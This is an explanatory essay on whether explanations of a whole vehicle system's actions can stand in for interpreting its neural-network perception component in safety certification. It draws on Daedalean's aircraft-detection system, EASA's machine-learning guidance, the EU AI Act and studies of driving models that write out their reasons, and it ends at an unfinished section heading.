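# Whether explaining a whole system can replace interpreting its machine-learning perception component in safety certification

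## The two kinds of explanation and the background to the question

Vehicles such as aircraft and cars increasingly use machine learning to interpret sensor data. A neural network can, for example, find other vehicles in a camera image, which hand-written rules have largely failed to do. Before such a vehicle enters service, an authority normally has to certify that it meets its safety requirements. An assessor, who may be a person or an organization, examines the evidence for that decision. Assessors can read conventional software, but nobody can read a neural network in the same way. The vehicle as a whole may still log a clear reason for each action, such as "climb: helicopter ahead". The question is whether such reasons can replace understanding the network when the assessor decides whether the vehicle is safe enough.

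### From camera to climb

The Swiss company Daedalean built a system that spots other aircraft with a camera. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, work through it in detail. The authors come from Daedalean and from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which develops Europe's common aviation safety rules, and their joint project ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Existing collision-avoidance equipment, such as the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), depends on the other aircraft carrying matching equipment. A camera needs nothing from the other aircraft. The chain runs as follows:

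1. A camera on the nose takes 12-megapixel colour images. Ordinary software masks out any part of the aircraft itself, normalises the colours and cuts the picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels.
2. A convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, processes each tile. Its output is a set of boxes around suspected objects, each with a category (fixed-wing, rotorcraft, drone) and a confidence between 0 and 1.
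3. A tracker, again ordinary software, links boxes from successive images into tracks. A single detection starts only a tentative track, which stays out of the output until the tracker confirms it. If the network misses the object in some images, the tracker can extrapolate from earlier ones.
4. Perhaps once a second, the tracker passes on the category, position, size and time to collision of each confirmed track. The aircraft's detect-and-avoid system merges these with traffic data from TCAS.
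5. The result appears on the pilot's display or, in a fully autonomous version, goes to a flight computer.

Only step 2 uses machine learning. The designers chose this because conventional software everywhere else makes the safety analysis easier. The network in that step is the perception component, which turns sensor data into judgements about the world.

The judgement about one patch of sky is a short row of numbers. Detectors of this type usually compute a score for each category and one for "no object". In one example from Cima and colleagues, the scores are 0.9 for fixed-wing, 0.05 for rotorcraft and 0.05 for no object, which clearly favours fixed-wing. In another, they are 0.45 for fixed-wing, 0.45 for rotorcraft and 0.1 for no object, which strongly indicates an object but leaves its type open. The scores look like probabilities, but unless engineers have checked the calibration,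 detections with a confidence of 0.9 may be correct much less than 90% of the time. The scores also don't show what in the patch produced them.

Now suppose that the system advises a climb because the tracker holds a confirmed rotorcraft track with, say, twenty seconds to collision, and a rule prescribes a climb in that situation. (The advice is an addition to the pilot version in the study, where the display only makes the pilot aware of traffic.) Engineers can check each part of this explanation against the log and the written rules. It is a system explanation, an account of why the whole system acted or advised as it did, which usually takes the perception component's output as given.

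A component explanation is an account of why the perception component produced a given output, or of how it produces outputs in general. For example, it might explain why the network classified a patch of an image as an aircraft, which the log and the rules do not show. The network may have responded to the shape of a rotor, the contrast against the sky, or something no engineer has thought of. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how the component produces its outputs.

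The two kinds of explanation can differ greatly. During development, an aircraft-detection network labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. It had learned from images of the R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a part with a similar triangular outline, and Cima and colleagues offer the resemblance as a clue to the cause. If such a detection reached the avoidance logic, the system explanation would be "climb: helicopter ahead", the same as for a real helicopter. It would be faithful in both cases, meaning that it would report what caused the advice. Testing with cones would expose the false alarm (detecting something that is absent, as opposed to a miss, which is failing to detect something that is present), but finding the feature that caused it takes a component explanation. If the triangular outline is the cause, it is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that goes with the right answer in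 the training data but not reliably in operation.

System explanations can also be hard. Avoidance logic is usually a set of rules, but some modern systems use large lookup tables generated by an optimisation algorithm, and Cima and colleagues compare these tables to neural networks. The contrast between a readable machine and an unreadable component therefore holds for the running example but could be less clear in a different design.

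### Why the assessor cannot simply read the network

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from specialists in the aircraft, car and railway industries, uses "certification" even where no external authority takes part. In civil aviation, an authority does take part. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives the target for transport aircraft as no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so flight testing alone cannot confirm such a rate. The same paper attributes aviation's safety record to a long-standing practice of specifying and understanding every step of a component, so that engineers can characterise how it fails.

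For software, the habit takes the form of traceability. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes how developers connect each function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software satisfies it. They also examine what happens when equipment fails or sensor data degrades. A safety case combines this material into a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument holds only for that use. For example, the operating domain of Daedalean's system (the conditions in which it may work) is daytime flight in good visibility, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, at 300 feet above ground or higher. Evidence from those conditions doesn't show that the system is safe at dusk.

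A safety case for a machine with a learned component has to connect what is known about the component to the safety of the whole machine. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) includes one such argument for a car, based on evidence about its perception component. The difficulty is deciding what that evidence should be.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, compare deep neural networks with systems that are easier to interpret. A simplified autopilot follows rules such as "if the nose drops, lift it", so engineers can look back after a flight and see which condition triggered which response. A small statistical model is nearly as easy to interpret. If it predicts salary from age and years of schooling, it has one main number for each, and a larger number for age means that age counts for more. A deep neural network has millions of such numbers,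 called weights or parameters, which combine in complicated ways to produce an output, and no single weight stands for a concept such as "rotor".

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, is small by today's standards, but one of its layers alone has about 885,000 weights. Cima and colleagues list that layer's dimensions as 384 filters, each a block of 3 by 3 by 256 weights.

"Black box" is a slightly misleading name, as Rudner and Toner point out. Engineers can inspect every weight and understand the arithmetic, but they lack a link from the weights to the concepts they care about. An assessor with the complete network could recompute the cone's score to the last decimal place and still not know why the network classified the cone as a helicopter. Delseny and colleagues explain that a learned component differs from conventional software because data, rather than instructions, determine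 what it does. The programmers never wrote down what a helicopter looks like, so an assessor has no such description to check.

### How CoDANN II sorts explanations

Cima and colleagues classify explanations by three properties: the object, the recipient and how understandable the explanation is.

An explanation can be of the system itself or of one of its outputs. Regulators, designers, pilots and accident investigators may all need explanations of outputs, and all except pilots may need explanations of the system itself. How easily they can understand an explanation depends on their time and expertise. A pilot in flight has seconds and an investigator may have months, so an explanation that suits one probably won't suit the other. More powerful explanations also tend to be more complex.

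They also borrow three tests of transparency from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton:

- Simulatability: can a person follow the entire model?
- Decomposability: do its individual parts make sense?
- Algorithmic transparency: do people understand the training procedure?

A linear model with fewer than ten meaningful variables passes all three. A deep network fails the first and passes the third. It passes the second only in part, because its inputs and sequence of operations make sense but its weights do not.

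In CoDANN II, a "system-level explanation" explains the learned model in general, as opposed to one of its outputs. The term can mislead readers because it sounds like an explanation of the whole machine. The explainability analysis of Daedalean's product deliberately covers detection and leaves out the avoidance logic. A "system-level explanation" is therefore a kind of component explanation, and anyone who quotes the report in favour of explaining the whole machine has misread it.

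The term also uses "explanation" loosely. Cima and colleagues hold that careful data collection, controlled training and a statistical argument about performance on new images together form a system-level explanation, and that it is stronger than any available for complex human decisions. That comparison deserves scrutiny because Daedalean sells the product. This kind of argument gives grounds to expect few errors, but it does not show why the network mistook a cone for a helicopter. Cima and colleagues accept that explanations of individual outputs would add something.

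CoDANN II also does not distinguish "explainability" from "interpretability", on the grounds that the definitions in the literature are too inconsistent to choose between. Rudner and Toner likewise treat the two words as synonyms. When a source calls for "explainability", readers can therefore tell only from context whether this means explaining the machine's action or the network's judgement. By contrast, Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York, includes the logic of the whole system among the things that need explaining, and lists it separately from the logic of the model and from individual decisions.

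### Explaining a system and making it safe

System explanations are also easy to confuse with system-level safety evidence, since both cover more than the network. Safety evidence shows that an error in one part will seldom lead to harm. If the camera system misses an aircraft that carries the right equipment, TCAS may still report it. This redundancy lowers the risk whether or not anybody can explain the miss. Daedalean's system also suppresses its output below 300 feet, so misidentifying a cone beside a taxiway should raise no alert. Suppressing the output makes this error harmless without correcting the network or making it easier to understand.

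Conversely, a machine with no backup could log a sound reason for every manoeuvre and still collide with something.

Cima and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the entire system in its environment, not of any one sensor or monitor. Their claim is about where hazards arise and where engineers can contain them. It doesn't follow that explaining the entire system is what counts, because an explanation helps contain a hazard only if somebody uses it to act differently.

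Some devices do both jobs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* presents a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the perception component during operation so that the system can respond safely. The monitor also produces readable statements about how operating conditions affect the component's reliability. An assessor would have to judge the protection and the statements separately, because either could be good while the other was poor.

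| What the assessor wants to know | What answers it | Where it falls in CoDANN II |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the system advise a climb? | System explanation | Outside the explainability analysis, which covers detection |
| Why did the network call this patch a helicopter? | Component explanation of one output | Output-level explanation |
| How does the network recognise helicopters in general? | General component explanation | System-level explanation |
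| What stops a wrong detection from causing a collision? | System-level safety evidence | Safety assessment |

### Three versions of the question

"Can system explanations replace interpretability?" may mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

On the strongest reading, an applicant who explained the machine's actions well would not have to explain how the network reaches its judgements. That would work only if the explanation contained everything the assessor would otherwise have learned about the network, and the cone suggests that it doesn't. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* also counts against this reading. It argues that even testing a network on images held back from training cannot be sufficient for an assurance case, and it proposes studying the network's internal workings to close the gap. A system explanation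 that starts from the network's output tests the network even less than held-back images do. However, this argument comes from researchers who are proposing their own method, and Cima and colleagues trust statistical evidence far more. They build their case on learning assurance, EASA's name for the controlled process of data collection, training and verification that supports confidence in a learned component.

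A more cautious reading allows replacement under stated conditions. For example, the operator (the person who uses or supervises the system, here the pilot) may have time to look out of the window and check, an independent sensor may cover the same airspace, or thorough testing may cover the whole operating domain. This version is much more plausible, but if the conditions would make the machine safe enough without any explanation, the safety comes from the pilot, the sensor or the tests, and the explanation has replaced nothing. Anyone who defends conditional replacement therefore has to show what the explanation itself contributes.

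On the modest reading, system explanations only add to other evidence. Daedalean's design fits this reading well. The display can show the pilot a small picture of each detected object, which makes a detection easy to confirm. The picture is nevertheless optional in the hazard analysis, which rates the loss of the video link as a minor failure on the assumption that pilots can decide how to avoid traffic without the picture.

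The authority's requirements determine which version an applicant would need to defend. In Europe, those requirements are still changing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for particular domains of aviation.

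## What certification rules require to be explained, and to whom

An assessor of an aircraft-detection system first has to work out which explanations the applicant must provide, and to whom. In European aviation, the most detailed answer is in Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It is guidance, because the rules for learned components are still only a proposal, and it covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

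### The standing of the Concept Paper

EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives and says it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Applicants are not legally required to follow it, but EASA can apply it to individual projects by referring to it in a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to handle a particular issue. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that EASA has already done this for early applications from several manufacturers. They add that the agency also uses special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the ordinary specifications don't foresee. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they see the process from the applicant's side.

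The UK Civil Aviation Authority has its own special condition, *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*. It draws on EASA's framework and gives the same reason for new requirements, which is that the current specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for machine learning.

Most of Issue 2 consists of numbered objectives, which typically begin "the applicant should". Objectives on explainability have the prefix EXP. EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance" to some objectives, giving its early view of what would satisfy them. EASA concedes that current technology may fall short of some objectives, so an applicant could fail to meet one for reasons other than poor work.

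### Certification needs and pilots' needs

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes development and post-operations explainability, which is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, from operational explainability, which is for end users such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

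EASA also lists why each audience needs explanations. Developers, authorities and investigators need them to establish causal relationships between the model's input and output, expose undesirable bias, find the kinds of input on which the model performs badly, and "support certification and oversight", among other reasons. The three reasons for end users are to build trust, anticipate what the AI will do, and understand its actions and decisions. Certification appears only in the first list, which is about as close as EASA comes to directly addressing whether explaining the whole system can replace interpreting its perception component.

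The layout of the guidance reflects the same split. EASA's first roadmap had a single building block for explainability. Issue 2 places development explainability beside learning assurance and moves operational explainability to human factors, the study of how people use equipment and make mistakes with it.

This division is by audience, so it doesn't quite match the one between component and system explanations. Like CoDANN II, Issue 2 separates explanations of the learned model from explanations of its outputs, and EASA notes that explanations of outputs may be useful to everybody. A heat map on the pilot's display, showing which pixels most influenced the "helicopter" score, would be a component explanation for an operator. An accident investigator, meanwhile, needs the log of the whole system as well as an account of the network. Anyone who cites Issue 2 on this question therefore has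 to check both who receives an explanation and what it explains.

### What engineers, assessors and investigators should receive

Under EXP-01, the applicant identifies everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, along with their responsibilities and expected expertise. EXP-02 covers what each of them needs. EASA expects the explanations to serve at least three goals: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting residual bias, and supporting the absence of unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the applicant should "identify and document the methods" that meet these needs.

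The traffic cone that Daedalean's network mistook for a helicopter is relevant to all three goals. Engineers would want to know which feature of the image produced the label, whether the R66 pictures had biased the network, and what other triangular objects it might mistake for helicopters. They could not learn any of this from the log entry "climb: helicopter ahead".

EASA refers applicants to CoDANN II for suitable methods. To explain an image network in general, engineers can visualise its filters or search for the inputs that activate parts of it most strongly. To explain a single output, they can use saliency maps, which are heat maps of influential pixels, or approximate the network locally with a simpler model. EASA calls this material illustrative and expects it to change with research. EXP-03 sets no threshold for how faithful an explanation must be. The applicant states the need,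 chooses the method and documents it, so the assessor has less to enforce than the wording suggests.

EXP-04 to EXP-08 cover monitoring. The system should indicate the level of confidence in the component's output, based on actual measurements or on a quantified uncertainty. It should also detect when inputs leave the approved range or distribution, when outputs leave their performance boundaries, and when confidence drops below the specified level. Engineers can build all of this without knowing how the network represents a rotor.

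Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide the means to record, and later retrieve, the data "necessary to explain, post operations, the behaviour of the AI-based system". For accident investigations, EASA expects enough data to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with the end user. Here a system log counts toward certification in its own right. After a collision, a good log could show whether the network missed the other aircraft, the tracker dropped it or the pilot ignored the alert. If the network missed it, investigators would need more than the log to find out why.

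EASA doesn't treat these explanations as an alternative to testing. It calls learning assurance a prerequisite, without which explainability is "impractical". It also acknowledges that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex model transparent enough.

EASA's rules for reusing a network show that the first three objectives, EXP-01, EXP-02 and EXP-03, depend on the network itself rather than the system around it. In one of EASA's examples, a model detects only aircraft for a detect-and-avoid function, and a developer later wants to use it for drones. All three objectives apply to the change, so the applicant would have to revisit the explanations of the network even if the avoidance logic and the log stayed the same. If the developer only moves the same network to a different computer, EASA expects no change under these objectives.

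### What the pilot should receive

EXP-10 to EXP-19 concern the end user. The applicant first characterises the need to explain each output that matters to a task. Explanations should be "clear and unambiguous" (EXP-11) and relevant (EXP-12). EASA considers an explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether a decision or action is appropriate.

EASA suggests that an explanation could include the goal of the action, the assumptions and context behind the training, the usual way of reasoning, the circumstances that the system took into account, strategic trade-offs and the sources of the data. For the climb advice, it might give the purpose (avoiding a collision), the source (the camera and not TCAS) and the rule that prescribes a climb. Explaining the reasoning could require more, because EASA mentions the steps in a decision and the weight of each factor. Designers can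 easily supply these for a written rule, but for the network they would need a component explanation.

The level of detail should depend on the pilot's expertise, the situation and the pilot's trust in the system (EXP-13), and the pilot should be able to ask for more (EXP-16). EASA's guidance on timing (EXP-15) counts what pilots learn in training as "latent explainability", since they can use it later to work out why the system did something. During the flight, an explanation may come before, during or after an action. The crew should know beforehand, for example, if the system is about to lower the undercarriage, because this affects the aircraft's performance. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation. With twenty seconds to collision, the explanation of the climb might therefore arrive after the climb, too late to help the pilot decide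 what to do.

Objective EXP-17, under which the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid, could matter most to whether explaining the system can replace interpreting its perception component. EASA names five attributes of a good operational explanation (understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity), and validity is the only one without an anticipated means of compliance. Issue 2 leaves open how broadly to read it. On a narrow reading, "climb: helicopter ahead" is valid if a helicopter track really did trigger the rule. On a broader reading, the applicant would also have to show that the network's basis for the label was sound, and would then need evidence about the component to satisfy an objective written for pilots.

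Pilots should also learn something about the component's reliability. EXP-18 covers training and procedures for when the monitors report low confidence or unsuitable conditions, and EXP-19 covers timely information about unsafe operating conditions. A warning such as "visibility below limits, detections unreliable" could be useful even though it doesn't explain any particular detection.

EASA describes explainability as one of many factors that contribute to "the perception people have on the trustworthiness" of a system. An assessor needs to know whether the system is trustworthy, and a pilot's confidence in it is weak evidence of that.

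In both chapters on explainability, EASA notes that methods chosen under EXP-03 may also help to satisfy the objectives for end users. Neither chapter says that an applicant may use explanations for end users to satisfy EXP-03. Neither prohibits it, but the omission may be deliberate, since EASA made the first point twice.

### What happens when the system has more authority

EASA sorts applications into three levels by how much authority the machine has. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it works in a team with one, and at Level 3 it operates with advanced automation. The need for operational explanations varies with the level, and not in a straight line:

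- **Level 1A, augmentation.** EASA's own example is an enhanced visual traffic display in the cockpit, which closely resembles Daedalean's pilot version. It requires no special operational explanations here, because the existing guidance for cockpit design is enough.
- **Level 1B, assistance with decisions.** A version that advised the pilot to climb would probably belong here. The pilot has to judge the advice, so EASA expects explanations that support the judgement.
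- **Level 3B, full autonomy.** EASA sees no need for explanations to the end user, for the simple reason that "There is no end user."

Development and post-operations explainability, by contrast, is expected at all levels from 1 to 3, and its depth varies mainly with how critical the function is. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that operational explanations can replace it. With a pilot's display, there may be no special operational explanation, and on a fully autonomous aircraft there is nobody to receive one. In both cases, the assessor still needs to know about the network.

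Bezzecchi and colleagues describe operational explainability as especially critical for Level 1 and 2 applications, but EASA exempts Level 1A from any new mechanism. An assessor who relied on their description could ask Daedalean for pilot explanations that the guidance doesn't call for.

### Whether an uninterpretable network can qualify

Issue 2 does not bar an uninterpretable component. EASA wants to open the black box "as much as practicable" and accepts that this may not always be possible. A separate building block, safety risk mitigation, addresses the risk that remains when an applicant cannot satisfy all the assurance and human factors objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues read the guidance the same way and expect additional safety measures where full insight into a model is not possible.

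An applicant might argue that the pilot, helped by a good explanation, is one of those measures. That could be a reasonable argument about risk, but it would not help the assessor learn how often the network errs or why.

EASA limits how safety-critical a machine-learning component can be. Aviation grades the rigour of development from A, for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. For supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, EASA will initially accept components only if they contain no items at levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, which works without labels, it will accept only level D. It cites limited experience and the lack of mature means of compliance for the hardest objectives. Opacity may contribute to both, but giving the pilot a readable explanation would not lift the limits.

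The applicant also cannot lower the assurance level by pointing to the rest of the aircraft. In conventional equipment, designers can sometimes assign a lower level to a part when independent parts back it up. Until EASA has more experience, it does not allow this for items inside a learned component. It would be odd to allow a reduction for an explanation when redundancy does not justify one.

### From guidance to proposed rules

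EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The notice is the first step from this guidance to regulation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that the main change is a single framework for all sectors of aviation, with requirements that vary with a system's authority and its effect on safety. The article lists explainability among the framework's elements, along with technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight.

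Explainability remains a subject of the proposed regime. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the areas of focus, and quotes EASA's aim of systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". Reliability and understandability are separate aims in this phrase, consistent with Issue 2. These descriptions don't show whether EASA has kept every EXP objective or relaxed those for developers.

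In the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller, who represents EASA in Southeast Asia, marks the topic of overreliance as "pushed" to human factors and the topic of interaction with AI as pushed to explainability. Both notes are about the ethics objectives. They don't move the explanation of a network's outputs from the assessor to the pilot, though they could easily give that impression.

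The emphasis may be changing. In a more recent overview for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes explainability as information that helps users, organisations and authorities understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". This description does not mention how the model works internally. The paper also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. The questions about AI assurance cover datasets, performance, generalisation and robustness, while explanations come up in the questions about the human role, alongside alerts, override and training.

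One could infer that EASA now relies more on tests for assessors and reserves explanations for operators. The inference is weak, because the paper is a four-page introduction with no regulatory force, and it warns against treating the themes as separate checklists. Even if the inference is correct, tests, not explanations to pilots, would have replaced component explanations. The paper also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

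The proposed rules are not final. According to Ryan, public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting the agency's responses. A second proposal will connect the general framework to the rules for individual aviation domains. AIN reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not appeared by September. EASA intends to amend all related certification specifications, as well as regulations on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes.

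EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, where the end user may be remote or absent.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, but Articles 13 and 14 apply to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules. EASA stresses that the two frameworks must be compatible. Daedalean would therefore meet the substance of Articles 13 and 14 by following EASA's rules.

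Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the deployer, the organisation that uses it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities, accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" suggest that the legislators expected some high-risk systems to lack this ability, and the wording would make little sense if the Act banned such systems.

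"Interpret" in Article 13 seems best read as understanding how reliable an output is, since most of the information in the article concerns performance and proper use. On this reading, an airline could interpret a confidence of 0.9 correctly if it knew how often such detections turn out to be right. A stricter reading would also require knowing why the network produced the output.

Article 14 covers human oversight while the system is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The provider has other duties under the same part of the Act, including technical documentation (Article 11) and accuracy and robustness (Article 15). Complying with Articles 13 and 14 doesn't fulfill these duties, so a provider can't establish that a system is robust by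 showing that its operator is well informed.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. For aircraft, EASA's rulemaking matters more than either date.

### The case-by-case route in the United States

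The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far preferred to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues infer from its 2024 roadmap that applicants will have to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and "can be understood or overseen by humans". The "or" would favor an applicant whose network is opaque but overseen by an attentive pilot. But the wording is Bezzecchi and colleagues' own, so an assessor can learn little from it about what the FAA would accept as proof.

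Their account of an actual project is more informative. Collins Aerospace, which employs one of the three authors, developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins chose a function of low criticality, level D, where the pilot always makes the decision. Its submission described the network's design and operating domain, the training data and procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing requirements.

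The pilot's role helped keep the criticality low, and the evidence about the network came from its design, data and tests. The list by Bezzecchi and colleagues does not include explanations to the pilot. The precedent has limits for aircraft detection, though. Engineers can compare the altitude network with a conventional algorithm that already computes the best cruising altitude, but they have no such algorithm for determining whether a patch of sky contains a helicopter.

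### International and road-vehicle standards

Applicants may cite documents from standards bodies, but none of those below is law in itself. ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability that covers both machine-learning models and whole AI systems. It describes methods that stakeholders, including industry, policy makers and end users, can use for their own objectives at each stage of a system's life. INCITS (2026), a US standards body, adopted it unchanged.

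TS 6254 is most useful to an assessor as a catalogue of methods. According to a summary of ISO/IEC (2025), it covers ways to evaluate explanations and the role of explainability in verification and validation, so it can help an assessor judge whether a saliency map is any good. But a guide to methods doesn't determine which explanations an aircraft needs, and complying with it would not by itself show that a detector is safe.

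Two documents for road vehicles start from the safety argument instead. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full standard. It addresses the risk that errors in an AI element make the vehicle behave unsafely, and gives guidance on safety requirements for the element and on the evidence for an assurance argument. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product and doesn't mandate any particular technology. A manufacturer could therefore include explanations of the car's actions in a UL 4600 safety case, but the assessor would decide whether they support a claim about the perception component.

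### Comparison of the texts

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Main recipients and content of explanations | Is an uninterpretable component barred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance that EASA can apply to individual projects | Engineers, authorities and investigators: the model, its outputs and records. Operators: support for their task, from Level 1B | No, but EASA limits criticality and expects mitigation of the remaining risk |
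| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal awaiting EASA's responses to comments | Explainability is one element of a general framework | Depends on the final rules |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028, and indirect effect on aircraft | Deployers and human overseers: output, limitations and proper use | No express ban |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Voluntary specification | Various stakeholders: methods for explaining models and systems | Not a certification rule |
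| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Assessors: evidence about AI elements and their effect on the vehicle | Depends on the assurance argument |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Assessors: a safety case for the whole product | No technology mandated |

None of these texts states that an explanation to the operator counts as evidence about the perception component. This finding is strongest for Issue 2, where EASA gives the two kinds of explanation different purposes and lets the developers' methods earn credit toward the pilot's explanations, but not the reverse. It is weakest for UL 4600, which allows the applicant to argue that such an explanation does count, and provisional for NPA 2025-07. In Europe, an applicant who can't interpret the network can still seek approval for less critical functions through learning assurance and measures against the remaining risk. An applicant who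 offers the pilot's explanation in place of evidence about the network would have to show, without help from the rules, that it gives information about what the network detected.

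## What an explanation of the system's action shows about its perception

Whether an assessor can learn anything about a detection from an explanation of the resulting action depends on what went into the explanation. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) presents a definition from a seminar working group. Roughly, a piece of information in a given form explains a thing to a target group if a typical member understands the thing after taking it in. The example is a navigation system that sends a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction. An engineer can find the reason, an accident on the skipped stretch, in the log of traffic messages. The average driver can't use the log but can get the same information from a symbol on the map.

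Rewriting a log for a pilot or an assessor changes only its form. If the log doesn't record how the network recognised a helicopter, a summary of the log won't include that information either.

### Tracing a decision through the modules

Many automated vehicles have separate software for sensing, planning and control. In *Towards Explainability in Modular Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2022) want engineers to be able to measure the uncertainty at each step and trace where an outcome came from. In Daedalean's system, an engineer can trace the advice to climb back through the rule and the track to the detections, and the trace ends at an image tile and a row of scores.

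A record of a planner's decisions can be very informative. Planners often score possible paths against objectives written by people, such as keeping away from obstacles, going fast and limiting sideways acceleration, so an engineer can see why one path scored better than another. Zheng and colleagues also built a planner for two-car races that chooses its moves on two scales, aggressiveness (its lead over the other car) and restraint (the time to a collision). The record of a race against a cautious opponent shows the planner raising its aggressiveness step by step until it wins. For control, they describe a filter that leaves a neural network's command unchanged if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with the nearest safe one. A log of both commands would show when the filter made a change.

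They treat learned sensing differently. Their network for working out a vehicle's position from laser scans also runs in reverse, so engineers can enter a position and compare the scan the network predicts for it with the real one. If the vehicle gets lost, the comparison can help explain why. This component explanation required a specially designed network, and engineers could not have obtained it by tracing the outcome back through the planner.

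### Rules and counterfactuals over the planner's inputs

The rule behind the climb already explains it. Engineers can add a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened under different conditions, by rerunning the planner with one input changed. For example, if the rule has a threshold of 25 seconds, a time to collision of 20 seconds produces the advice to climb and one of 40 seconds does not. With ordinary software, the answers are exact. The method even works for the large lookup tables in some avoidance systems, because engineers can query a table that is too large to read.

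*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts objects in road scenes into three kinds. An object is active if removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no effect now but could gain one through a single feasible move within half a second, and a distractor if neither applies. For example, if a car drives through a junction because the light is green, the light is active, a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk is dormant, and a car parked on the shoulder is a distractor.

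The same test works on a planner's list of detected objects. Removing the helicopter from the list shows that the advice depended on the detection, but engineers have to change the image to learn what the detection depended on.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some newer systems have no separate planner with readable inputs. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces a path for the vehicle, often with text that describes the scene or gives reasons. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a prominent example. It processes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, then generates a "Chain of Causation", a short text that links evidence in the scene to a driving decision, such as stopping for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. A second part of the model, the action expert, generates the car's path for about the next six seconds.

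NVIDIA expects readable reasons to make the model more interpretable and potentially to support safety checks during driving. It reports that the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that only predicts paths. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, made its reasoning and actions 37% more consistent.

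*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve the driving. NVIDIA's accuracy and simulation figures are evidence of functional reasoning. The consistency figure is closer to evidence of faithfulness, but a text and a path can agree without one causing the other, because both may follow from the same images.

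The model's design makes this possible. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert draws on stored internal data for the whole sequence, which includes the images, the motion history and the written reasons. The camera images can therefore influence the path without going through the text, as well as through it.

### Whether the written reason causes the action

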